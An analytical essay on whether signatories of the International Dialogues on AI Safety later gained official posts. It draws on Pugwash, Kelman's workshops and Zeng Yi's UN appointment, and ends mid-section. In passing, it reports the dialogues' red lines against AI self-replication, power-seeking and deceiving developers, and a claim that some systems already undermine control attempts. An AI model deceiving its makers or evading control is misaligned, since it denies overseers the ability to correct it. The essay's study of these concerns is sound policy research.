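# How participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues came to hold official posts

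## Unofficial dialogues, official posts and three explanations of the link

Track II diplomacy is talk about state policy between people who do not officially represent their governments. In track I, officials negotiate for their states, and in track 1.5, some officials join an unofficial meeting. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes track II as informal contact between private citizens or groups, though these "private" participants may run a state laboratory or know a minister well. The meeting counts as track II so long as everyone speaks in a personal capacity and nobody can commit a government to anything. A scientist can then float a proposal that no ministry has approved, and the ministry is free to ignore it.

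Since October 2023, AI scientists and policy experts from China and the West have held a series of unofficial meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to discuss how to make sure that advanced AI systems are safe and beneficial. Several people who signed the statements from these meetings have also held official posts, including seats on UN bodies, the chair of an international scientific assessment and jobs at national safety institutes. This overlap does not show that the talks led to the posts, because eminent people are often invited to both and governments have their own reasons for choosing whom they appoint.

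### How the dialogues work

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to CHAI's press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (31 October 2023), CHAI held the event in partnership with the non-profit FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation. One stated purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

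The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the series. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after helping to develop the first meeting. It began as a project inside FAR.AI, which announced the Forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

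Meetings last two to about four days. In Beijing in 2024, participants discussed technical and governance questions on the first day and ended it with a consensus statement, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The Venice meeting followed much the same order, with a group of policymakers on the second day, and in Shanghai the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The discussions are closed, but outsiders can read the statement in English and Chinese, with the names of those who signed it.

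Much of this follows advice that Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) gave organisers in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommended confidentiality about who said what, a published readout, and guests from third countries so that the event would look less like a contest between the US and China. The report is a useful manual written partly by an insider. It carries the same date as the press release for the first IDAIS statement, which Heide signed. Heide was also the statement's press contact and went on to lead the Safe AI Forum.

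A meeting's attendees and signatories can differ. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai but does not list Zhou as a signatory for that meeting. Someone could also sign remotely without attending.

### Five meetings and what the signatories asked for

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, demand independent audits, and ensure the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, meaning a behaviour or capability that the statements rule out. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and called for a global network of institutions for safety research and governance.

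The signatories proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. IDAIS reports that the Chinese officials who heard the proposal were enthusiastic. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) "enacted", which could mislead readers because the signatories had no power to enact anything.

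The statement from the September 2024 Venice meeting, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Berggruen Institute, called AI safety a "global public good", an area in which states should cooperate whatever their rivalry elsewhere. Its signatories proposed international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, a more complete set of safety guarantees for advanced systems, and funding for research into ways to verify the safety claims of developers and states. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the series to the Cold War conferences of scientists from East and West that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison comes from a co-host, since Noema is the Berggruen Institute's magazine.

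In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories focused on deception by AI systems, pointing to evidence that some already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and more work on systems that are safe by design.

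IDAIS held its fifth meeting, planned for early 2026, on 17–19 April at the Royal Society in London, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four original conveners among the signatories. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute. The signatories turned to misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and warned that such people would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, even with minimal resources. They asked the leading AI countries, particularly the US and China, to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. They also proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and a legal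 compact under which a model that reaches an agreed level of cyber capability would face testing and a delayed release.

### Official posts and the power they give

Posts differ in how much their holders can decide without someone else's consent. Advisers serving in a personal capacity can decide the least. They write, comment and recommend, and governments may ignore the result. The 39 members of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024, had this kind of role. So did the IDAIS conveners who sat as individuals on the steering committee of the May 2026 scientific exchange behind Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). An AISI, or AI safety institute, is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI or represents a country on its risks.

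A government nominee also gives advice, but with a state's backing. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the UK commissioned after the Bletchley summit, has a panel of nominated advisers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member, and that the independent experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. This suggests that a nominee could press for a change but not impose one.

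The chair of an assessment has more authority. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has "ultimate responsibility" for the whole document and oversees its development from beginning to end. Many governments read the report, though none of them has to act on it.

The head of a safety institute ranks above the chair and has staff, a budget and a say in which models the institute tests and how. An ordinary employee of the institute shares in this work but has much less control over it, so on some questions a chair with no staff will matter more than the employee.

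Negotiators have the most power, because only they can commit a state. Negotiating posts in AI are recent and few. In September, Xiao Qian (2026) recalled in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the US and China had held their last official AI dialogue in May 2024, and that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start another. IDAIS met three times between May 2024 and May 2026. By the end of September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were reporting on the new official dialogue in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

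People tend to have less personal freedom as they gain power. A participant who becomes a negotiator works from instructions, and so may find it harder to act on what the dialogues proposed than a colleague who only advises and may say anything. The chair of the Report is something of an exception, with both personal freedom and a wide audience.

### Three explanations of an appointment

Organisers of dialogues favour the view that participants carry ideas into official work. A scientist may leave a dialogue with a proposal, a better grasp of the risks or useful contacts on the other side, and use these in an official role. The participant acts as a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in getting governments to adopt an idea. Guest and colleagues find safety dialogues promising because they may raise concern and understanding among people who matter to AI, and may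 lead to deeper cooperation between states. As evidence they point to the international networks of experts that seem to have helped nuclear arms control. The political scientist Peter Haas and the social psychologist Herbert Kelman built general theories of this phenomenon. Guest and Williams add that track II talks could lead to new institutions, such as an equivalent for AI of the UN's climate panel. The Safe AI Forum describes its work in similar terms in MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, where it offers to turn technical tools into practical proposals for coordination between countries.

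This argument does not by itself explain the appointments. In the mechanism Guest and colleagues have in mind, participants agree on what their own institutions and countries should do, and then press for it. A laboratory director can do that without changing jobs. Ideas can also reach politicians without their proponents holding office. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that two IDAIS signatories, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of MIT, spoke about existential risk on 30 April 2026 at a Capitol Hill meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. To explain an appointment, and not merely a policy, the ideas view needs evidence that officials chose the person for the proposals, or that the post made a difference to the proposals afterwards.

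The second explanation is that participants were chosen for both dialogues and official posts because of their existing standing. Dialogue organisers and governments both want famous scientists and experienced policy people, and they pick from much the same short list, so a dialogue and an appointment can follow one another without either causing the other. It is hard to find anyone who has argued this at length about AI dialogues, but the membership of the first meeting gives it some support. The 19 signatories listed in the CHAI release include two Turing Award winners, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Sana Khareghani, who had headed the UK Government Office for AI before the dialogue.

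The third explanation is that governments appoint dialogue participants to serve their own interests. A participant with contacts abroad can give a new institute credibility, win a country a place in an international process or keep an unwelcome proposal out of it. No author seems to have made this case explicitly about appointments, but similar suspicions are common. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones, and note that this may limit what the Chinese participants can say. Their example is the Beijing Academy of AI, which develops advanced models and gets its funds from the central and Beijing governments. Guest and Williams mention an American complaint that the US has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. The complaint is about talks, not posts, but people who hold it will probably be suspicious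 of a Chinese participant's appointment too. The explanation applies equally to other countries. A small state that hosts scientists from both powers may gain influence it could not get from its own AI industry.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart in three places where evidence may exist.

| Explanation | Order of dates | Content of official texts | Who does not get a post |
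|---|---|---|---|
| The person carries ideas | The dialogue comes first, and the person takes up the proposal there | Specific demands from a statement appear after the person arrives, and earlier drafts lack them | Equally eminent people who never took part, or who took part and disagreed |
| The person had prior standing | Comparable posts come before the first dialogue | The text reflects general expert opinion and would read much the same under another eminent author | Participants with good ideas and little reputation, such as junior researchers |
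| The appointment serves the government | The date follows the government's calendar, for example a summit or a change of policy | The text fits the government's earlier positions and omits demands that would bind it | Participants who criticise the government, however eminent |

The published record makes it hard to test the explanations by comparing dates. IDAIS now gives 31 October 2023 as the date of the first meeting, but its press release from that day says the meeting took place "earlier this month". The UN advisory body also began work in October 2023, so a difference of a few weeks matters. The UN and governments also choose people well before they announce them, so an appointment announced a month after a dialogue may have been under way for half a year. Job titles need the same care. On its list for the 2023 meeting, IDAIS describes Bengio as chair of the Report, an office that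 did not yet exist when the participants met. The press release from the time describes him as founder and scientific director of a research institute in Montreal.

When an official text matches a dialogue statement, a distinctive demand is better evidence of influence than a common one. "Global public good" is weak evidence because it is a stock phrase in international policy and was already in the 2023 statement, a year before Venice made it a headline. The demand that developers spend a third of their research budget on safety is much better evidence, and so is the London proposal for a legal compact on delayed release. Even a close match doesn't show how a demand reached an official text, because participants presented the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements to officials or policymakers in person, and an official could have copied a sentence from one. Influence can also run from governments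 to the dialogues. The London signatories wanted evaluation capacity that builds on existing efforts, and some signatories of the dialogue statements have come from official bodies, such as Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's safety institute and signed in Beijing and Venice. A demand may therefore reach a dialogue from a government office and later return to one.

The people without posts are the most informative group and the hardest to study, because governments seldom publish their shortlists. Outsiders can see only which signatories hold no office, and the reasons may be mixed. Some never wanted a post. For others, taking part in the dialogue may have reduced their chances. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders could regard a meeting between Americans and Chinese as improper dealing with an adversary, which might hurt the careers of those who attend. If so, an eminent American participant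 with no government post is weak evidence against the standing explanation, and a government that appoints a participant despite the risk must have seen some advantage in it.

### How all three can be partly true

Suppose a mid-sized country has a well-known computer scientist, Professor Dahl. She won the national science prize in 2019 and joined a ministry committee on algorithms in schools in 2021. In March 2024 she attends her first dialogue and signs a statement asking developers to report any model that can copy itself to another server. In October, five weeks before it is due to host an AI summit, the government founds a safety institute and makes Dahl its head. The institute's first testing guide, in 2025, includes a rule on self-copying worded almost the same as the statement.

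The prize and the committee put Dahl on the minister's shortlist of four, and would have done so even if she had never gone to a dialogue. The summit set the date of the appointment and tipped the choice in her favour, because her closest rival, Professor Moe, was just as eminent but unknown to the foreign delegations, and had attacked the government's data-centre subsidies in the press. Having attended a dialogue helped Dahl as a credential, regardless of anything she learned there. Once in office, she used what she had learned to add a rule on self-copying to the testing guide in her first month, which the ministry's draft had not covered. So her standing explains why the minister considered her, the government's interest explains why and when she got the post, and the ideas she brought from the dialogue explain part of what she did in it.

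Slightly different facts would favour different explanations. If the ministry's draft had already contained the rule because an official heard the proposal on the second day of the dialogue, the idea would have reached the government without Dahl. If she had published an article on self-copying models in 2022, she would have brought her own idea to both the dialogue and the ministry, and the dialogue would have added at most some signatures. If the young researcher who drafted the sentence at the dialogue had applied for the same job and not been shortlisted, that would be evidence that standing mattered more than ideas. An outsider would know the dates of the dialogue and the appointment, could compare the two texts, and might find the 2022 article, but would most likely not see the ministry's draft or the shortlist of four.

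## Scientists and negotiators who made the same move, 1957 to 1993

Appointments are better documented for Cold War arms control and the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the early 1990s than for AI, because many participants wrote memoirs and historians have read much of the official record. In both fields, people who had met the other side unofficially later held government posts or advised leaders, decades before the first IDAIS meeting.

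### Jerome Wiesner and the Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They were responding to a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others asked scientists from both blocs to confer. More conferences followed, under rules much like those of later track II meetings. Soviet participants had less freedom than those rules suggest, because the Soviet authorities decided who could travel.

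Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT who had worked on radar during the war, did not attend the first Pugwash conference, but he joined President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee a few months later. In 1958 he was staff director of the American delegation to official talks in Geneva on preventing surprise attack, and in 1960 he advised John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. He went to the Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of November 1960, about three weeks after Kennedy won the election. Kennedy made him science adviser in January 1961. Walt Rostow, an MIT economist who had also helped the campaign and gone to Moscow, became deputy national security adviser at the same time.

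Wiesner's prior standing explains his appointment almost completely, and much of what he did in the post. He argued for a ban on nuclear tests, supported the creation of an arms control agency, and opposed deploying Nike-Zeus, an early system for shooting down missiles. He had published an article on comprehensive arms limitation in the journal *Daedalus* in autumn 1960, before he left for Moscow.

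The ideas he took there were largely American. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces nuclear arms control to a community of American experts. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories and models to predict what one would be like. Adler argues that these ideas became policy in Washington, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. One of them was that defences could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's shield. On this account, Pugwash mattered more as one of the routes by which American ideas reached Soviet scientists than as a source of ideas for Wiesner. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument about defences in June 1967, but his government accepted limits within five years. Persuasion may be part of the reason,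 but by then the US had also begun to build its own system, which gave Moscow something to bargain for.

A Pugwash proposal also entered the test ban negotiations. At a conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", to detect underground explosions. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy that he would accept a few of them.

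Khrushchev also offered two or three on-site inspections a year. He thought Washington would settle for that number, partly because of private remarks by Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, and by Wiesner to a Soviet scientist. A professor could have said the same thing at a conference with little consequence, but Wiesner was the president's science adviser, so his remark sounded like an offer. Kennedy never went below seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground tests legal.

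### Evgeny Velikhov and Frank von Hippel

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov was already a senior Soviet figure before he became known in the West. He worked at the Kurchatov Institute, the centre of Soviet nuclear research, and had been a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences since the late 1970s. In 1983, after President Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, Velikhov became chairman of a new committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. His unofficial contacts came mostly through this committee and talks between the American and Soviet academies, and much less through Pugwash.

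Velikhov also knew Mikhail Gorbachev, and travelled to Britain with him in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Western writers usually call Velikhov an adviser to Gorbachev, which describes his access better than any title he held. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 without waiting for the Americans. In 1986 Velikhov's Academy agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. This was a large concession from a state that had resisted inspection for decades, and it undercut the argument that nobody could verify a test ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium while the work was under way.

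Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts based partly on Soviet sources, offers an explanation of why Velikhov could achieve so much. Few outsiders could get a proposal to the top of the closed, centralised Soviet state, but the leader could quickly carry out any that did get there. In the US, many people had access to someone in government, but their proposals then had to survive Congress, the armed services and rival agencies. By this reasoning, a friend of Gorbachev could influence policy more than a mid-level official in Washington could.

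Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and a leading figure in the Federation of American Scientists, had worked with Velikhov's committee since the early 1980s on how to verify limits on nuclear weapons. He had also written about the trouble with advising from the inside in *Advice and Dissent*, his 1974 book with Joel Primack, which the political scientist Peter Haas cites for its critical view of scientists' role in government decisions. In 1993 von Hippel joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as assistant director for national security, his first government job of that kind. He worked on cooperation with Russia to secure plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and returned to Princeton after a little more than a year.

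Von Hippel fits the ideas explanation best of the three men. He had held no comparable post before, he had already worked with Soviet colleagues on the subject he handled in office, and those colleagues were useful to a White House that needed Russian cooperation. The election of a Democratic president also mattered, since the Reagan and Bush administrations would hardly have chosen such a persistent critic of their nuclear policy. His effect is harder to measure. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on the scientists and strategists who supported the American-Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s, points out that many of them later faltered. Observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests, which an assistant director could do little about.

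Andrei Kokoshin, who worked with Velikhov on the scientists' committee, reached a higher formal rank than either man. He became Russia's first deputy defence minister in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new government needed civilians who understood defence. His appointment owed at least as much to the change of regime as to the dialogues.

### Herbert Kelman's workshops

The arms control scientists became advisers, while in the Middle East some participants in unofficial talks became negotiators. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, used a method he called interactive problem solving, based on the work of John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar. In these talks, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians met in private for several days, and academics guided them through each side's needs and fears before anyone proposed a solution. Kelman thought of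 applying the method to the Middle East in 1967 and began intensive work there in 1974.

Kelman's workshops were meant to change the participants, who would then carry the change into politics at home. The Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* records that he preferred people who had political influence but no official post. They could speak freely in the workshop, and politicians would still listen to them afterwards.

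In 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised each other and signed the first Oslo agreement. Kelman (1995), in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough*, argued that two decades of workshops had helped make this possible by preparing a group of people to negotiate productively, producing ideas that the negotiators could use, and making both publics more open to a new relationship. The first claim had some visible support, since a group that Kelman ran from 1990 included Palestinians who joined or advised the negotiating team when official talks opened in 1991, and Israelis who took government posts after Labour won the 1992 election.

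The claim is difficult to test because Kelman chose participants for their political influence, and such a group will supply some negotiators and ministers whether or not its members learn anything in the workshop. The timing also follows politics closely, since the Palestinians moved into official posts when formal talks began and the Israelis did so when their party came to power. The Oslo agreement came from a separate channel, which two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, opened in Norway with PLO officials in January 1993. They stayed in the talks after Israeli officials joined in the spring, so they are a more direct example of unofficial participants becoming negotiators.

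Kelman was also judging his own work, which is common in this field. Harold Saunders, who wrote *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, an introduction for policy makers, with Diamond, Kelman and others, ran dialogues too. He had moved in the opposite direction, from American assistant secretary of state to unofficial work. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) listed 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and gathered practitioners to discuss what had worked. They concluded that nobody had yet validated the practitioners' beliefs about what helps ideas reach official talks.

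### Çuhadar's comparison of water and Jerusalem

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) was a more careful attempt to measure the effect, comparing four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. Water is partly a technical matter of quantities, wells and pumping rates, on which hydrologists from both sides can often agree. Jerusalem involves sovereignty and religion, where an expert's opinion counts for less. If unofficial talks helped only where experts have authority, the initiatives on water should have done much better than those on Jerusalem.

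In both subjects, organisers relied mainly on working with influential people, as Kelman had, and the initiatives affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. Participants learned things that later helped the official talks, but the terms of an agreement seldom came from the unofficial side. Çuhadar found only one successful transfer to an outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political leaders were willing. A dialogue's organisers control only the first of these conditions.

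She also found that uneven transfer of people and ideas from the two sides was a barrier. Suppose that three Israelis from a dialogue join their country's delegation and none of the Palestinians do. The Israelis would bring a shared vocabulary and a draft compromise that the Palestinian negotiators had never heard of and might suspect was a trap. An appointment on one side can therefore be a success for the person but do little for the negotiations.

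Four initiatives in one conflict are a small sample, and a single success does not show whether all three conditions are necessary. The comparison is still more informative than Kelman's account because it includes failed attempts. Tracking transfer has remained difficult for later researchers. Paffenholz (2023), who studied it in the Yemeni and Syrian wars through interviews, devotes an appendix to the problem.

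### Expert communities inside government

Haas's *Introduction* (1992) sets out the best-known theory of why official posts should matter. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Leaders turn to such a network when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis. By explaining the problem, the experts narrow the range of policies that leaders consider.

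The influence lasts if members then take jobs in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. There they no longer depend on a minister to consult them, and the community can keep promoting its views until a later crisis discredits its advice. Haas thinks they will also resist pressure from their employers better than ordinary officials, because their beliefs and their outside colleagues make it harder for them to change position. His examples include corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their findings on the ozone layer against their company's immediate economic interest, and C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but refused to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

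Haas acknowledges a version of the objection that governments pick experts who already agree with them. Some of the political scientists he draws on assume that leaders defer to technical advice only when it serves ends they already have. He accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision and can blame them if it goes wrong. But he argues that leaders in an unfamiliar situation may not know which policy serves their interests, so they cannot simply choose advisers to match. Experts hired for political reasons may also push policy further than their patrons intended and keep their authority after the crisis has passed.

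The answer explains what happens after an appointment better than it explains the choice of whom to appoint. Kennedy may have been unsure how to verify a test ban, but he knew that Wiesner favoured one and that Edward Teller, an equally eminent physicist, did not. Twenty years later Reagan listened to Teller on missile defence. In both cases the expert supplied arguments and technical detail, and the president chose which expert to listen to according to his own inclinations.

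Haas argued that researchers who want to show that experts influenced policy should establish what the experts believed from their early publications and testimony, then compare policy before and after they became active. They should also look at countries where the experts were absent and identify a plausible policy that the government would otherwise have adopted. Few researchers have done all this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked at scientists, one case at a time.

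### Judging later appointments by these cases

Wiesner went to Moscow for Pugwash in November 1960 and entered the White House in January 1961, but Pugwash does not explain his appointment or his policies. He already had a seat on Eisenhower's committee, and his article in *Daedalus* had already set out his policies. Evidence of this kind is public for most scientists and doesn't require access to government files.

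Official posts are a poor guide to influence. Velikhov gained more influence from Gorbachev's trust than von Hippel did from a White House title. Posts are the least reliable guide in centralised states, where outsiders have the least chance of seeing who talks to the leader.

The older cases cannot show how often unofficial talks lead to official posts. Historians remember Wiesner and Velikhov because they had influence, but hundreds of other scientists attended Pugwash meetings without joining a government. The older cases also differ from AI because the superpowers owned their nuclear weapons. A physicist who convinced the leader had convinced the person who could stop the tests. Private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, so an adviser who convinces a minister may find that the minister cannot bind the companies.

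## Zeng Yi and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 to 2024

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the first IDAIS signatory to gain a new international post. On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 39 members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, including Zeng. Five days later CHAI published the first IDAIS statement, with Zeng among the signatories.

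The dialogue can hardly have led to Zeng's seat, even though the two announcements came close together, because the UN stopped taking nominations nearly seven weeks before the scientists met.

### The dates of 2023

The UN proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 as part of a wider programme on digital cooperation, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Guterres returned to the idea after chatbots became popular. On 12 June 2023 he announced that he intended to create the body, as New India Abroad's *UN Secretary-General calls for AI watchdog* (2023) reported. On 18 July he told the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) that he was convening it.

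Nominations to the UN advisory body opened on 9 August 2023. The UN technology envoy's office asked for names by 31 August, in an email forwarded by Moreira (*UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, 2023). The first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) ran from 18 to 20 October (Tsinghua University, *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023).

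The dialogue could have won Zeng the seat only if the UN had chosen him, got his agreement and completed the list in the six days after the dialogue met. The invitations had probably gone out well before the launch, because Guterres thanked the members there for agreeing to serve, and they held their first meeting the next day.

*High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the UN first planned for up to 32 experts, so it may still have added some names late. The organisers of IDAIS must also have sent invitations before October, and Zeng may have talked with them over the summer. But anyone the UN added late should still have come from the nominations it received by 31 August. By then Zeng had addressed the Security Council, at the meeting where Guterres described his plan.

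### How the UN chose 39 members

Anyone could nominate an expert, including themselves. The Secretariat wanted people with leading expertise in a field relevant to AI governance, and a body balanced by region, gender, age and discipline. It received more than 2,000 nominations and chose 39 people from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Few countries had more than one member, but China had two and the United States three, based on the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

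For some members, serving in a personal capacity was partly a formality. Nine held posts in national governments, parliaments or courts when Guterres named them, including the UAE's minister for AI and Singapore's chief AI officer. Five others worked for technology companies. One co-chair, Carme Artigas, was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and the other, James Manyika, was a senior vice-president at Google.

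Zeng is the only one of the body's 39 members on any IDAIS signatory list. If the dialogues had been a route to the UN, more of their participants would probably have joined the body, but none of the four IDAIS conveners got a seat. The UN did not simply pick the most famous computer scientists. Canada, where Bengio works, had no member. Perhaps nobody nominated Bengio, or Bengio declined.

The other Chinese member, Zhang Linghan, is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who writes about the regulation of algorithms. She also sits on an expert committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. She signed none of the IDAIS statements, so a Chinese scholar with experience advising ministries could evidently join the UN body without going through the dialogues.

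### Zeng's career before the dialogue

Zeng had served on committees of this kind for about four years. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of AI and several universities, research institutes and companies published the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng, who directed the academy's centre for AI ethics and safety, was one of the main people behind them. Most of the principles are general commitments on issues like privacy and fairness, but one encourages continuous research into the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

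Also in 2019, China's science ministry set up a national committee on AI governance, with Xue Lan as chairman and Zeng as a member. Xue later signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. He and Zeng, also an IDAIS signatory, had therefore worked together on official advice to the Chinese government years before IDAIS began.

In 2020 UNESCO appointed a group of experts, including Zeng, to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in November 2021. The biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* show that at least two other future members of the UN body belonged to the group: Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who led the drafting, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of the Saudi Shura Council. At least three members of the advisory body had therefore served in the UNESCO group,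 compared with one from IDAIS. The UNESCO group had finished its work two years before the UN chose the body's members. Zeng also sat on the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health, which produced guidance in June 2021.

The Security Council invited Zeng to speak in July 2023. The meeting was one of the main events of Britain's month as Council president, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Britain was already planning the Bletchley summit. The two outside experts were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zeng argued that AI could cause human extinction in the near term by exploiting human weaknesses, and in the long term because nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. His full text is in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of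 international peace and security* (2023). He had thus raised the main concern in the first IDAIS statement three months before anyone signed it. In September, *Time* magazine included him in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, along with at least three others who joined the advisory body.

Zeng's appointment also suited the Chinese government. In the Security Council debate, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and, like him, supported a central role for the UN in coordinating AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, published Zeng's speech the next day. On 18 October, the day the Ditchley Park meeting opened, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported talks at the UN on a new international institution for AI.

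Zeng sat on a Chinese national committee and probably would not have taken a UN seat against Beijing's wishes. But Beijing's approval explains little about why he was chosen, because many Chinese academics would have had it. Far fewer had served at UNESCO and the WHO, as he had. More posts followed, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety.

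### The extinction statement of May 2023

Zeng also belonged to an informal network of people worried about extreme risks from AI, which predated IDAIS. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed it in full. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

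At least four future members of the UN body had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by 31 May, more than two months before the UN opened nominations. They were Zeng, Manyika, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk.

The overlap with IDAIS is much larger. At least nine of the 19 signatories of the Ditchley Park statement had signed the sentence in May, including Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Max Tegmark. Tallinn and Tegmark had also helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks. So when Zeng signed at Ditchley Park, he had already publicly endorsed the other signatories' main concern.

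Signing the same statement is weak evidence of a personal connection. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and people could sign without having met. Only four of the body's 39 members had signed, so the UN was evidently not choosing people for their views on extinction.

The statement may still have affected the UN more than any dialogue did that year. Two weeks after it came out, Guterres said that AI's developers were raising the loudest alarm about it. In July, before IDAIS had first met, he told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

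### The reports and the IDAIS demands

Guterres did not ask the body to concentrate on such risks. When he launched it, he spoke about misinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wanted recommendations on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

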